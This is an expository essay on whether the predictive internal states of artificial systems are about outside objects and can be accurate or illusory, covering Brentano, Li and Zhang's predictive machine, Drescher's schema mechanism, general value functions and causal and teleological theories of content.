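# Intentionality in artificial systems: whether a machine's predictive states are about outside objects and can be accurate or illusory

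## What it is for a state to be about something, accurate or illusory

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Thoughts, perceptions, sentences and maps can all have it. A belief that Paris is in France is about Paris and France, and a fear of spiders is about spiders. Most things are not about anything. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) contrast a sock, which does not represent anything, with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", which represents the world as being a certain way and so can be true or false. The word "intentionality" has little to do with intending to do something. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and hatreds.

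The topic now matters for machines because many artificial systems learn by predicting their own next input, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. In doing so, they build up internal states that people readily describe as being about words, balls, roads or faces. It is hard to say whether that description is literally true. Li and Zhang (2025), in *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, think prediction is enough to make it true. In their view, a machine that groups its signals by what they predict thereby has states about outside objects, and the same predictions determine whether those states are accurate.

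### Brentano's two marks

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He wrote that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself" and that no physical phenomenon does anything like it.

The first mark of intentionality is that the object need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates this by comparing kissing with worshipping. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, then Caesar existed. But the ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus and Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth, though neither Zeus nor the fountain exists. In a 1911 appendix, Brentano observed that relations such as larger and smaller, or cause and effect, require both things to exist, while thinking requires only the thinker. He suggested calling thinking "quasi-relational". PhilPapers' *Brentano*,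 a bibliography page edited by Uriah Kriegel, notes that scholars dispute whether he had changed his mind, since the 1874 passage reads naturally as placing the object inside the mind.

The second mark is that a thought is about its object under one description and not another. This idea comes more from Gottlob Frege's 1892 work than from Brentano. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the French prime minister in 2001, then Chirac kicked the man who was prime minister in 2001. With beliefs, this kind of substitution can fail. Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining, because she doesn't know that both names refer to the same planet.

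In 1957 Roderick Chisholm turned both marks into tests for sentences that report mental states, but each test misclassifies some sentences. Nobody can know that Cicero denounced Catiline unless he did, so reports of knowledge fail the existence test, although knowledge is surely about something. Anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, since they were the same man, so reports of plain seeing fail the description test. Statements about laws of nature pass the description test, although a law of nature is not a thought about anything. The marks are better read as symptoms of aboutness than as a definition of it. They still rule out treating aboutness as simply causing, touching or resembling, because those relations require both things to exist and hold whatever names anyone uses. So the fact that an apple caused a state in a machine with a camera cannot be all that makes that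 state about the apple.

Whether a state has an object, which object it has, and whether it is accurate about that object are separate questions that are easy to confuse. If someone looks into a mirror without realising it, she may see a red fish that seems to be in front of her but is really behind her. Her experience has an object, which on the natural reading is the fish behind her, and it is accurate about the fish's colour but not its location. A theory could answer any one of the three questions correctly and get the others wrong. Piccinini's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* makes a related distinction between explaining how a state can be directed at something false and explaining how it can be about something that does not exist. These differ because a false belief can be about something real, as a false belief about Jospin is.

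### Vehicle, content and accuracy conditions

The word "contents" can mean what is physically inside something, such as a bucket, or what something conveys, such as the stories in a newspaper. *The Contents of Perception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that most philosophers now use the word in the second sense. The newspaper's ink and paper are the *vehicle*, the physical thing that carries the content. Everyday words often blur vehicle and content. "Belief", for example, can mean the state a person is in or the thing she believes.

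In a neural network, the vehicle is a pattern of activations, a list of numbers at some stage of the computation. Anyone with access can print the list, but the numbers alone don't show what the pattern is about. Cappelen and Dever imagine a credit-scoring network, SmartCredit, that causes a customer named Lucie to be refused a mortgage. Lucie points to one neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means about her. The bank can't tell her, even though it can show her every number in the network.

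A state's content is usually specified by its *accuracy conditions*, meaning how the world would have to be for the state to be correct. An experience as of a red apple on a shelf is accurate if there is a red apple on the shelf. Philosophers who explain perception this way are called representationalists, or intentionalists. They require accuracy conditions as well as directedness because a state can be directed at something without being accurate or inaccurate. Someone looking for a bottle of inexpensive Burgundy is in a state with an object, but what he seeks is not the kind of thing that is true or false. If a machine's state were directed at an apple in that way and represented nothing further about it, the state could not be mistaken, and so could not be illusory. As Müller (2007) notes in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, misrepresentation is also representation.

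The fact that people get misled does not by itself show that experiences can be inaccurate. A car in the driveway may mislead someone into thinking that the neighbour is home, but nobody calls the car inaccurate. The further claim has some support, because people do assess experiences themselves. When a red fish looks blue, the look is wrong whether or not the viewer believes it. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Her belief is right but the appearance is wrong, so it seems that the appearance can itself be correct or incorrect. Not everyone finds this decisive. *Siegel's Contents*, a critical discussion of Susanna Siegel's book on visual experience, credits her with being one of the few who argue for the point.

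### A red lamp taken for a red apple

Li and Zhang supply a convenient example. Someone glances across a dim room, and it looks to her as if there is a red apple on the shelf. If a red apple is there, her perception is accurate, or *veridical*. If the thing on the shelf is a small red lamp, she has an *illusion*: she sees a real object, and it appears other than it is. If the shelf is empty and nothing else is there for her to see, she has a *hallucination*. (Engineers also say that a language model "hallucinates" when it fluently states a falsehood. That is a different notion, and no perceiving need come into it.)

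The lamp is red and roundish, and it is where it seems to be, so whether the woman's *visual experience* is wrong depends on how much vision represents. Siegel defends a "rich" view, on which an experience can represent far more than colour and shape, and could represent something as being an apple. On a thinner view, vision represents only properties like colour and shape, so her experience is accurate and the mistake lies in the judgement she bases on it. Soteriou, in *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, avoids this complication by using the example of an experience as of a red object when the object seen is green. A similar complication arises with machines. An early stage of a network may track redness and roundness and be correct about the lamp, while a later stage classifies it as an apple. Whether "the system" is accurate therefore has no definite answer until someone specifies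 which state is in question.

Naive realists deny that perceiving is fundamentally a matter of representing anything. They say that when someone sees an apple for what it is, her experience consists in a direct relation to the apple, and the apple is a constituent of the experience. Charles Travis concludes that experiences have no accuracy conditions, because a piece of the environment presented to a viewer is not the sort of thing that can be correct. In his example, a viewer sees Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and takes them to be having an affair. The viewer may be wrong about the affair, but the sight of their hands touching is neither true nor false.

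Bill Brewer's account of illusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out, applies easily to the lamp. His example is a piece of white chalk that looks red under abnormal lighting. The viewer sees the chalk, which in that light has "visually relevant similarities" with standard red objects, such as how it reflects light and how the visual system processes that light. By the same reasoning, the woman sees the lamp. At that distance and in that gloom, it resembles an ordinary red apple. It would have that look even with nobody in the room, and her error begins when she takes it for an apple.

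Hallucination is harder for naive realists to explain, because when the shelf is empty there is no apple for her to be related to. They typically reply that a hallucination is a different kind of state, one that the subject merely cannot tell apart from seeing. Critics answer that whatever brain condition suffices for the hallucination could also occur when she sees a real apple. If that condition already explains how things seem to her, the relation to the apple appears to add nothing to the explanation. Naive realists have several replies, but none is generally accepted. Schellenberg (2017), by contrast, maintains in *In Defense of Perceptual Content* that perceiving something is constituted by representing it.

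This dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. Naive realism is a view about conscious experience, and it allows that judgements have truth conditions. If a robot's internal state sends its gripper towards the lamp as if to pick up fruit, that state plays roughly the role of a taking, and one can ask what would make it mistaken. Naive realists would still reject the quick inference from "the lamp misled the system" to "its perceptual state was inaccurate".

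### Original and derived content

A paper map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong only because people draw and read maps under certain conventions. The map's content is *derived*, meaning that it depends on someone's interpretation. A hiker's belief that there is a bridge ahead seems to have its content without anyone interpreting it, and philosophers call this kind of content *original*. John Searle relies on this distinction, and argued that running a program could never by itself give a machine original content. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp version of the distinction, arguing that natural selection produced the supposedly original content of human minds.

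A thermometer is a borderline case between derived and original content. The figure 20 printed beside the tube has only derived content. But the mercury's height varies with the temperature whether or not anyone looks, and in that sense it carries information about temperature that no interpreter put there. Fred Dretske hoped to build intentionality out of such lawful connections, and they do show a weak form of the second mark of intentionality. A compass needle carries information about the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, even though they live there, because no law ties the bears to the place.

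However, information in this sense cannot be false. Müller illustrates the difference between carrying information and representing with the "Weather Rock" that hangs outside an Australian club. When the rock is wet it is raining, and when it swings it is windy. The rock also expands in the heat, so it carries information about temperature much as the mercury in a thermometer does. But only the thermometer has the job of showing temperature, because people made it for that purpose. Müller then asks whether this makes the thermometer a representation in its own right or only one for its makers.

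Cappelen and Dever imagine a program that processes images from a car's camera and blinks a red light when there is a stop sign ahead. Its programmer privately decides that the light will now mean there is a giraffe ahead, but doesn't change the code. If the light's meaning came wholly from the programmer's intention, the device would now be a very bad giraffe detector. That is hard to believe, which suggests that how the device works, or how it came to work that way, helps determine what its states are about. The example is far from a proof, and Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they have not refuted the sceptic who thinks it is only loose talk to say that a program's states are about anything.

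### What a predictive system does

SmartCredit learned by imitating people. Its programmers compared each output with the score a human assessor had given the same customer, and the program adjusted itself to reduce the difference. A system that learns by prediction uses its next input instead of a human score. It forms an internal state from the input so far, uses that state to predict what comes next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself.

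A next-word predictor given the text "She put the kettle on the" turns those words into a pattern of activations, from which it computes a probability for every word it could produce. Suppose it gives "stove" a probability of 0.2 and the text does continue with "stove". The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, here about 1.61. A probability of 0.8 would have reduced the error to about 0.22. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern how one stage feeds the next, so that "stove" would get a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

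A video predictor works the same way on pictures. Suppose it has received several frames of a ball rolling towards a box. It forms a state, computes brightness and colour values for the next frame, and measures their error against the real values, for instance by summing the squared differences across pixels. When the ball is behind the box, no pixel shows it, but the network still needs a state that varies with the ball's position and speed to predict where and when it will reappear.

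"Adjusting" refers to two processes that happen at different speeds. During training, the weights change slowly. While the system runs, its state changes with every new word or frame, usually with the weights fixed. Some designs use the prediction error to correct the state immediately, whereas an ordinary language model in use just takes in the next word and computes a new state.

In both examples, the error is the difference between predicted and received input, whether words or pixels. The ball itself is not part of the calculation, so whether a low error means the system is right about the ball depends on what makes a state accurate. On the *correspondence account*, a state is accurate when the world is as the state represents it. On the *predictive-coherence account*, which Li and Zhang favour, a state is accurate when it fits the system's wider experience and the predictions that have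 held up.

Li and Zhang's reason is that people confirm that an apple is there by touching it, looking from another side or checking again later, and each of these checks is one more prediction. Both accounts imply the same verdict about the lamp once the woman crosses the room and finds a bulb and a cord. If she leaves without checking, her perception was still wrong on the correspondence account, but a defender of the coherence account has to say whether the checks she never made count.

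## A machine that infers objects from predictions

Li and Zhang begin by imagining a machine shut in a room, whose only contact with the outside is a panel of lights, and ask how its internal states could come to be about anything outside. In the 1980s, Gary Drescher built a program that learns in much the same way, and Richard Sutton and others have since implemented a related idea on real robots. These systems make it easier to see which parts of the proposal matter.

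### The room, the lights and the buttons

The machine receives all its input through an array of signal lights. It has no information about how the sensors outside switch the lights on, so it cannot work out what is outside from a pattern of lights. It also has an array of buttons, and the next lights to come on depend partly on the current lights and partly on which button it presses. Some lights are good for the machine and others are harmful, and it tries to get more of the good ones.

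The room represents the human nervous system. The lights correspond to sensory signals, and the buttons to everything a person can do, including shifting attention without moving. The good and bad lights correspond to events that human genes mark as helpful or harmful to survival. Li and Zhang take this view from Immanuel Kant, who held that people know only how things appear to them and organise those appearances with structures that their own minds supply.

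The machine relies on rules such as "light 1 plus button A leads to light 2". Li and Zhang think rules about single lights will rarely hold, because two causally connected things in the world would each have to match exactly one light. They expect rules about groups of lights to hold more often. Under their *prediction principle*, the machine finds and stores rules in which one group of signals, together with an action, predicts another group. It then "defines" the outside causes of the two groups as objects. A football, for instance, produces a group of visual signals and a group of tactile ones. Each group predicts the other, so the machine arrives at the concept of a football. In their other example, which is purely visual, the signals for a rectangle predict the signals for right angles, and the machine gets both concepts from this.

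The *exploration principle* applies when the signals at one moment are not enough to predict anything useful. The machine then acts to get more, so the group of signals extends over time. Suppose someone is looking for a T among many Fs, and the T is too far from the centre of her gaze to make out. The blurred patch supports two rival predictions, that a closer look will show a T and that it will show an F. Both include the action that would show which is right.

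The machine cannot learn every regularity, so it follows the *priority principle* and learns those that bear on its survival. If light 2 plus button A leads to a good light, light 2 becomes worth getting, and so does whatever leads to light 2. The network of rules spreads outwards from the lights that matter, so two machines with the same sensors but different needs could divide the same surroundings into different objects.

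The *recall principle* lets the machine correct its mistakes. Suppose it has learned that light 2 plus button 1 leads to a good light, but when it presses button 1, the good light stays off. It may also have a rule that light 3 plus button 1 leads to the good light, and it can't tell which rule to correct unless it can go back to the signals it received before pressing. So it has buttons that switch earlier groups of signals back on, along with an extra light that marks them as recalled, so that it can distinguish a recalled football from one in view.

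### From predictive groups to outside objects

Li and Zhang argue from these principles to intentionality in a few sentences. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. When one group of signals, together with an action, predicts another group, the machine defines the outside causes of those signals as objects.
2. The machine recalls only groups of signals that have predictive power.
3. So whatever the machine recalls is a group of signals that it uses to define an outside object.
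4. So whatever the machine recalls points to a specific outside object, and is about that object.

The word "defines" could mean just that the machine treats certain signals as belonging together. A machine can do that even if nothing outside it unites the signals, so this reading doesn't imply an outside object. Or the word could mean that the machine picks out an object as *whatever causes these signals*. This reading is more promising, but a description of that kind may not pick out anything. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was causing an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan. The oddity was real and quite regular, but the planet did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the orbit without one. The name "Vulcan" referred to nothing, even though Vulcan had been defined as the cause of a real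 oddity.

A defender could reply that footballs are not like Vulcan. It would be an astonishing coincidence if sight and touch kept agreeing with nothing behind them. That is a good reason to believe that some common cause exists. But then the existence of the cause makes the reference succeed, and the machine's act of defining does not. The most that the prediction principle supports is a conditional: if a suitable cause exists, the machine's state is about it. (A state might still be about something that does not exist, as the Greeks' worship was about Zeus, but Li and Zhang claim that it points to a specific external object.)

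The machine's rules map lights and buttons to lights, and none of them includes a term for a football. Li and Zhang, describing the machine from outside, add that the signals have a cause and that the machine defines it. A *generative model*, by contrast, assigns probabilities to hidden causes and to the input those causes would produce, so it has at least a variable that could stand for the ball. A table of rules from lights to lights could make equally good predictions without such a variable.

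The rectangle example makes this problem worse. The visual and tactile signals of a football have one cause, and the machine gets one concept from them. The signals for a rectangle and for its right angles also predict each other, but the machine is supposed to get two concepts from them, and the rectangle and its angles are connected geometrically rather than causally. The prediction principle provides no way to decide whether two groups of signals indicate one object, two objects, or an object and one of its properties.

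Some rules will also hold only by chance. Suppose the panel has 100 lights that flicker at random, each on half the time. The chance that light 7 follows light 3 on ten occasions out of ten is 1 in 1,024. But there are 10,000 ways to choose a first light and a following light, so about ten such perfect records should occur by luck. Groups of lights provide vastly more candidates. More experience would eliminate most of these rules, but until then the machine would have "defined" objects that correspond to nothing. Li and Zhang do not say how reliably a rule must hold before it counts.

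The claim that the machine recalls only predictive groups is hard to reconcile with the purpose of recall. Recall is needed most when a prediction has failed, and the group recalled may be the one whose predictive power was spurious. That group will often appear in other rules that are still good, but the argument holds only if it always does.

The claim that a group is about an object because it is used to define that object also needs support. A detective may define the culprit as whoever left a certain fingerprint. Her case file is then about the culprit, but the fingerprint is only evidence. Something in the machine would have to play the part of the case file, and Li and Zhang do not identify it.

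### Can a recalled state lack an outside trigger and still point outside?

In Li and Zhang's account, pressing a recall button reliably brings back the same past signals. This is a predictive relationship, so by the prediction principle the machine defines an object from it. Li and Zhang identify that object with conscious experience and say that no external object triggers it, because signals already inside the system set it off. They use this to explain why nobody can describe an experience objectively. The claim that the object has no external trigger seems to contradict their argument about intentionality on the next page, where they say the same object "inevitably indicates a specific external object".

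The two statements can both be true, because one thing can trigger a state that is about another. If the smell of chlorine reminds someone of her grandmother, the smell triggers the memory, but the memory is about her grandmother. Likewise, a recall button can switch on a group of signals that originally came from a football, and the group can still be about the football.

But on this reading, the recalled state gets its aboutness from the original perception. The recalled signals can be about a football if the original ones were, but recall can't give them an object if a faulty sensor produced the originals. Recall therefore adds nothing to the case for aboutness, which rests entirely on the original perception and on the disputed claim about defining. Recall is also a counterexample to that claim as it stands. It shows that a reliable predictive relationship doesn't guarantee an outside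 cause, since the cause here, as Li and Zhang themselves insist, is inside the machine.

### Drescher's synthetic items

Unlike the closed room, Drescher's program, the schema mechanism, has a place for a hidden cause. He described the program, which was inspired by Jean Piaget's account of how infants learn, in a 1989 thesis and a 1991 book, *Made-Up Minds*. In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, Ramstad (1993) rebuilt most of it from the published descriptions to check whether Drescher's results depended on undocumented details of the original program, and concluded that they did not.

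The program controls a simulated robot with one hand and a limited field of view, on a seven-by-seven grid that also holds two objects. It has ten basic actions, such as moving the hand left or shifting its gaze forward, and about 140 on/off signals, which Drescher calls items. It starts with no information about which actions affect which items. It learns *schemas*, each consisting of a context, an action and a result. One schema might be that if something is touching the left edge of the hand (the context) and the robot closes the hand (the action), it will be holding something (the result).

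The program builds such schemas from statistics. It starts with a schema that contains only the action of grasping and predicts nothing. It then finds that the "holding something" item comes on more often after grasping than after other actions, and makes a new schema with that result. The new schema is unreliable, so the program searches for items that were on when the schema succeeded, finds the one for touch at the left edge of the hand, and adds it to the context. This is close to the prediction principle, but it includes a working procedure for finding the rules.

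Some schemas stay unreliable whatever the program adds. In Ramstad's example, a schema predicts that shifting the gaze to a certain position will lead to seeing a certain visual detail of an object. The object moves among four positions, so the schema works only about a quarter of the time, and when the robot is looking elsewhere, no basic item shows where the object is. But the object moves only about once every 200 time steps. If the chance of a move is the same at each step, a glance ten steps after a successful one will succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

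When a schema is unreliable overall but tends to succeed if it succeeded last time, the program creates a *synthetic item*. When the item is on, it indicates that the schema would succeed if the robot tried it. A successful glance switches the item on and a failed one switches it off. Without a new glance, the item keeps its setting for about as long as past runs of success or failure have lasted, then goes to "unknown". It also goes to "unknown" if indirect evidence from other schemas conflicts, though a glance overrides indirect evidence.

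Drescher (1987), in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, stresses that synthetic items are not just logical combinations of items the system already has. He suggests that they might retrace how infants come to recognise that objects persist when unperceived. A synthetic item has two features we would want in a state about an unseen object. It can be on while the robot is looking away, and it can be wrong. If the object moves five steps after a successful glance, the item stays on, although the schema would now fail. The item is wrong from that moment, even if the robot never looks again, because it is defined by what *would* happen if the robot looked.

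It is less clear that the item stands for an *object*. Its definition includes only a glance and a visual detail. Something must persist for the successes to come in runs, but a light that stayed on for long stretches could produce the same runs as a thing on a square, and so could a different object with the same detail. Ramstad writes only that the system "appears to gain some idea of the concept of objects". The item most directly picks out whatever condition makes the glance succeed.

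### Predictive knowledge in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Many such agents learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. According to *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sutton made the much broader claim in 2009 that all knowledge is predictive. In 2011 he and his colleagues applied this idea on a robot using *general value functions*, which predict any signal the agent receives, not only reward. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) says that a large collection of these predictions "constitutes knowledge".

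A general value function answers a question with three parts. The *policy*, π, is the way of behaving that the question is about. The *cumulant*, *c*, is the signal to add up. The *discount*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later signals count, and it can change with the situation. The value of a state *s* is the expected discounted sum:

$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,c_{t+1}+\gamma_{t+1}c_{t+2}+\gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}c_{t+3}+\dots \mid S_t=s\,\right]$$

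For example, a robot in the dark might have a bumper that signals 1 when it touches something and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy is to keep driving forward. The discount is 0.9 until the bumper touches something and 0 from then on, which ends the sum. If a wall is three steps away, the signals will be 0, 0 and 1, and the value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. At two steps the value is 0.9, and at one step it is 1. The value therefore behaves like a measure of how near the wall is, although the bumper signal is the only sensor reading in the formula.

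One such number can be ambiguous. If there is an even chance of a wall three steps away and of no wall at all, the value is half of 0.81, or about 0.41. A wall that is certainly there but nine steps away gives almost the same value, 0.43. A further prediction with a discount of 0.5 separates the two cases, because it gives 0.125 for the possible near wall and 0.004 for the certain far one. One reason to have many predictions is that together they constrain what could be out there much more tightly than any of them does alone.

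*Temporal-difference learning* lets the robot learn before it bumps into anything, by correcting one prediction mostly by reference to the next. The value now should equal, on average, the next signal plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the robot's estimate is 0.50. It moves one step, the bumper stays at 0, and its estimate in the new position is 0.80. If the discount factor is 0.9, the earlier estimate should have been closer to 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is 0.22 higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, the robot raises it to 0.522.

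In *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011), Modayil, White and Sutton had a robot learn about two thousand predictions at once, over periods from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. A laptop updated them all more than ten times a second, and most of the learning took under half an hour. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), a robot learned answers to 795 questions about policies while behaving partly at random. To test the answers, the researchers stopped the learning, made the robot follow the policy in question, and measured the signals that came in. The predictions could therefore be wrong by a standard independent of the robot's own estimates, though that standard concerned signals rather than outside objects.

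The policy, the cumulant and the discount determine what such a prediction is about, and an engineer usually chooses them. According to *What's a Good Prediction?* (2020), changing the settings of the learning method changes how the system approximates a value function, but not "what the value function is about". *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies the method to machines that wear out. If the cumulant is a signal that equals 1 for every hour a pump keeps running, with no discounting until the pump fails, the value is the number of hours the pump can be expected to last. That number is about a pump because somebody connected the signal to one, and to that extent its content is derived, like that of a map.

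Some newer agents choose part of what they predict. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes agents that generate and adjust their own predictive questions, keeping to those that help with the main task. An engineer no longer chooses the questions, but they still concern signals or features the agent already has. The agent needs something more before a prediction about a price signal becomes a prediction about a company.

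*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a result close to the claim that any sufficiently capable agent must form states about the world. If an agent that does not see everything does nearly as well as possible at a suitable range of bets on future observations, its memory must distinguish any two histories that lead to different predictions. This supports Li and Zhang's view that a successful machine will sort its signals by what they predict. However, the theorem does not require the agent to distinguish two arrangements of the world that would always produce the same observations.

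The same work shows that an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it predicts. An agent that gives a light a 0.6 probability of coming on will place the same even-money bet as one that gives it 0.9. Telling them apart requires offering bets at other odds.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent trained only to collect reward in Crafter, a simple survival game. The researchers changed one detail of a situation while holding the rest fixed, and recorded how the agent's value estimate moved. The estimate was sensitive to the conditions under which the player can collect a diamond, and to the effects of food and water on health. The agent was not trained to predict any of these things, so an engineer's choice of prediction target does not explain the sensitivity. But the estimate also depended heavily on which tools and materials the player was carrying,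 which the researchers interpret as a measure of how far the episode has advanced. A state that responds to a sword may therefore be tracking how much reward is left to collect rather than the sword itself.

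## How a state gets conditions under which it is wrong

Knowing only what activates a state leaves it unclear what the state tracks, as with the Crafter agent's value estimate. Since the 1980s, philosophers such as Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan have tried to identify what else a state needs before it can be wrong about something, and their proposals have different implications for the red lamp.

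### A detector that is never wrong

Suppose an engineer trains a network to find apples. She starts with photographs of shelves that people have labelled "apple" or "no apple". She then connects the network to a robot arm and continues the training, rewarding the system whenever an apple ends up in the fruit bowl. One internal state, D, comes on when the network classifies something as an apple, and it sets the arm moving. No lamps appear in the training. The engineer then installs the robot in a house where a small red lamp sometimes stands on the shelf. These are invented figures for winter evenings, when the light is poor:

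| What is on the shelf | How often it is there | Chance that D comes on |
|---|---|---|
| An apple | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The red lamp | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Something else, or nothing | 0.65 | 0.02 |

D is on about 34 per cent of the time (0.285 + 0.045 + 0.013 = 0.343). When it is on, there is an 83 per cent chance that an apple is there (0.285/0.343) and a 96 per cent chance that either an apple or the lamp is there. D also carries more information about "apple or lamp" (0.73 bits) than about "apple" (0.55 bits). The standard measure is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another.

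If D is about whatever it carries most information about, then it is about apples-or-lamps, and it is correct when the lamp turns it on. If a tin of tomatoes turns D on once a month, D is about tins of tomatoes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that if a state represents whatever causes it, anything that would have caused a mistake becomes part of what the state represents, so there is no mistake.

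Using the probability of D given the object, instead of the reverse, doesn't help much. D is slightly more likely to come on given an apple (0.95) than given an apple or the lamp (0.94), so a rule that picks the higher probability would favour "apple". But that would be luck, because under the same rule a glossier lamp that turned D on 99 per cent of the time would make D a state about lamps.

This is the *disjunction problem*, named after the logician's term for an "or" statement. Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. In the usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses at length, someone mistakes a fox for a dog in poor light. But the problem also arises without error. If Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, Scott has made no mistake, but a theory still has to exclude the talk that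 caused his thought from the thought's content.

### Separating the right causes from the wrong ones

In 1977 Dennis Stampe made one of the earliest suggestions, that a state means only what causes it in normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years of growth, although a tree may add no ring in a very bad year. In daylight the lamp's cord is easy to see and only apples turn D on, so D means "apple". Fodor asked why D should keep its daylight meaning at dusk. One could equally say that D means "apple" in daylight and "apple or lamp" at dusk, and nothing about the causes favours either description.

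Under Dretske's strict definition of information, a state *indicates* an apple only if, in the relevant circumstances, the probability of an apple given that state is exactly one. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it wouldn't if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began ringing them. Indication can't be false, so Dretske needed another source of error. He proposed a learning period in which a teacher makes sure that only dogs, say, trigger the pupil's state. Once the state has the function of responding to dogs, a fox that triggers it produces a false thought of a dog. By this reasoning, D means apple and is wrong about the lamp.

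Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the state if one had turned up the day before training ended, so the pupil might just as well have learned "dog or fox". The engineer could answer that she would have labelled a picture of the lamp "no apple", and training would then have corrected the network. But then D's content would depend on what she meant by her labels, which would make it derived.

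Fodor also complained that nobody can say when learning stops. This objection is weaker for many machines, because their learning ends at a definite moment, when an engineer freezes the weights. Dretske's strict definition of indication is a bigger problem, because D indicates apples only if the probability of an apple given D is one. A network starts with random weights and will almost certainly make mistakes while it learns. If D came on even once for a tomato during training, that probability was below one, and D never indicated apples.

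Fodor's own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, doesn't rely on a learning period. Foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would still trigger it even if foxes didn't. On this theory, a state means the cause on which all its other causes depend in this one-way fashion. Fodor added that the dependence must hold at a single time. Otherwise Pavlov's dogs would be a counterexample, since the bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, and salivating doesn't mean food.

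Fodor can't use the network's training on apples to show that the lamp's effect on D depends on the apples' effect. That training is a fact about the past, like the history of Pavlov's bell, and his theory depends on what would happen if someone altered the network now. If the images of an apple and the lamp at dusk are nearly the same, an alteration that stopped either one from turning D on would also stop the other. The dependence then runs both ways, and D means neither. The same difficulty arises for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people called jade before they could tell them apart. If the network can separate apples from the lamp in daylight, Fodor at least has a chance of counting the lamp as an error.

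Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a drug or an electrode could produce almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could produce it too. This objection is even more pressing for machines, because an engineer can write a value for D straight into the computer's memory, and her ability to do this doesn't depend on apples. So D, like every other state in the network, has a cause that violates Fodor's condition.

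### What a state is for

*Teleosemantics* derives a state's content from what the state, or the system that makes or uses it, is for. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even if disease stops it from secreting any. Karen Neander defines an organ's function, roughly, as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. An organ can therefore have a function it cannot perform. Teleosemanticists explain false representation in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error and unreliable representation among the approach's advantages.

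Many teleosemanticists accept learning as a source of functions, and training a network looks similar, since it keeps changes that reduce error or increase reward. But natural selection favors some rival variants over others, while the usual training procedure only computes which way to adjust each weight. Justin Garson has argued that selection can occur without copying, as long as some things are kept and others are not, and this might cover training. Training is in one respect a better source of functions than evolution, because it adjusts individual weights, whereas Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape the firing of particular neurons.

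The resulting content depends on which component's function one considers. Millikan considers the *consumer* of a state, the part of the system that uses it. D's consumer is the arm, which acquired through training the function of getting apples into the bowl. The arm's response to D can succeed only if an apple is there. D therefore means that an apple is there, and it is false in the case of the lamp.

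In her later work, Neander asks what the *producer* of a state has the function of responding to. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. On Millikan's approach the frog's state means something like "food", while on Neander's it means something closer to "small, dark and moving". The network that produces D learned to respond to colour and outline, so on Neander's approach D means "red and roundish". D is then correct about the lamp, and the mistake is in reaching for it. This resembles the thin view of perception, on which the woman who sees the lamp is mistaken only in her judgement.

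Nicholas Shea calls an outcome a *task function* if the system produces it across a range of inputs and conditions, and if natural selection, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised it. A state's content comes from whichever of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves that outcome. Filling the bowl with apples is a task function because the robot does it from many starting positions and training stabilised the behaviour. D's correlation with apples, not lamps, explains this success, so for Shea, too, D is wrong about the lamp.

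The main objection to teleological theories, according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are indeterminate. Suppose rabbits evolve neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. Natural selection would have favoured sensitivity to things that look like dogs as much as sensitivity to dogs. Millikan and Neander replied that only real dogs eat rabbits, so only dogs explain why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar answered that the best explanation might refer to predators with certain characteristics, rather than to dogs or things that look like them.

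The reply about dogs works well for the lamp, because a bowl of red lamps would have earned the robot nothing. It works less well for a red plum, because if no plum reached the bowl during training, the history of rewards doesn't determine whether D means "apple" or "red fruit of about this size".

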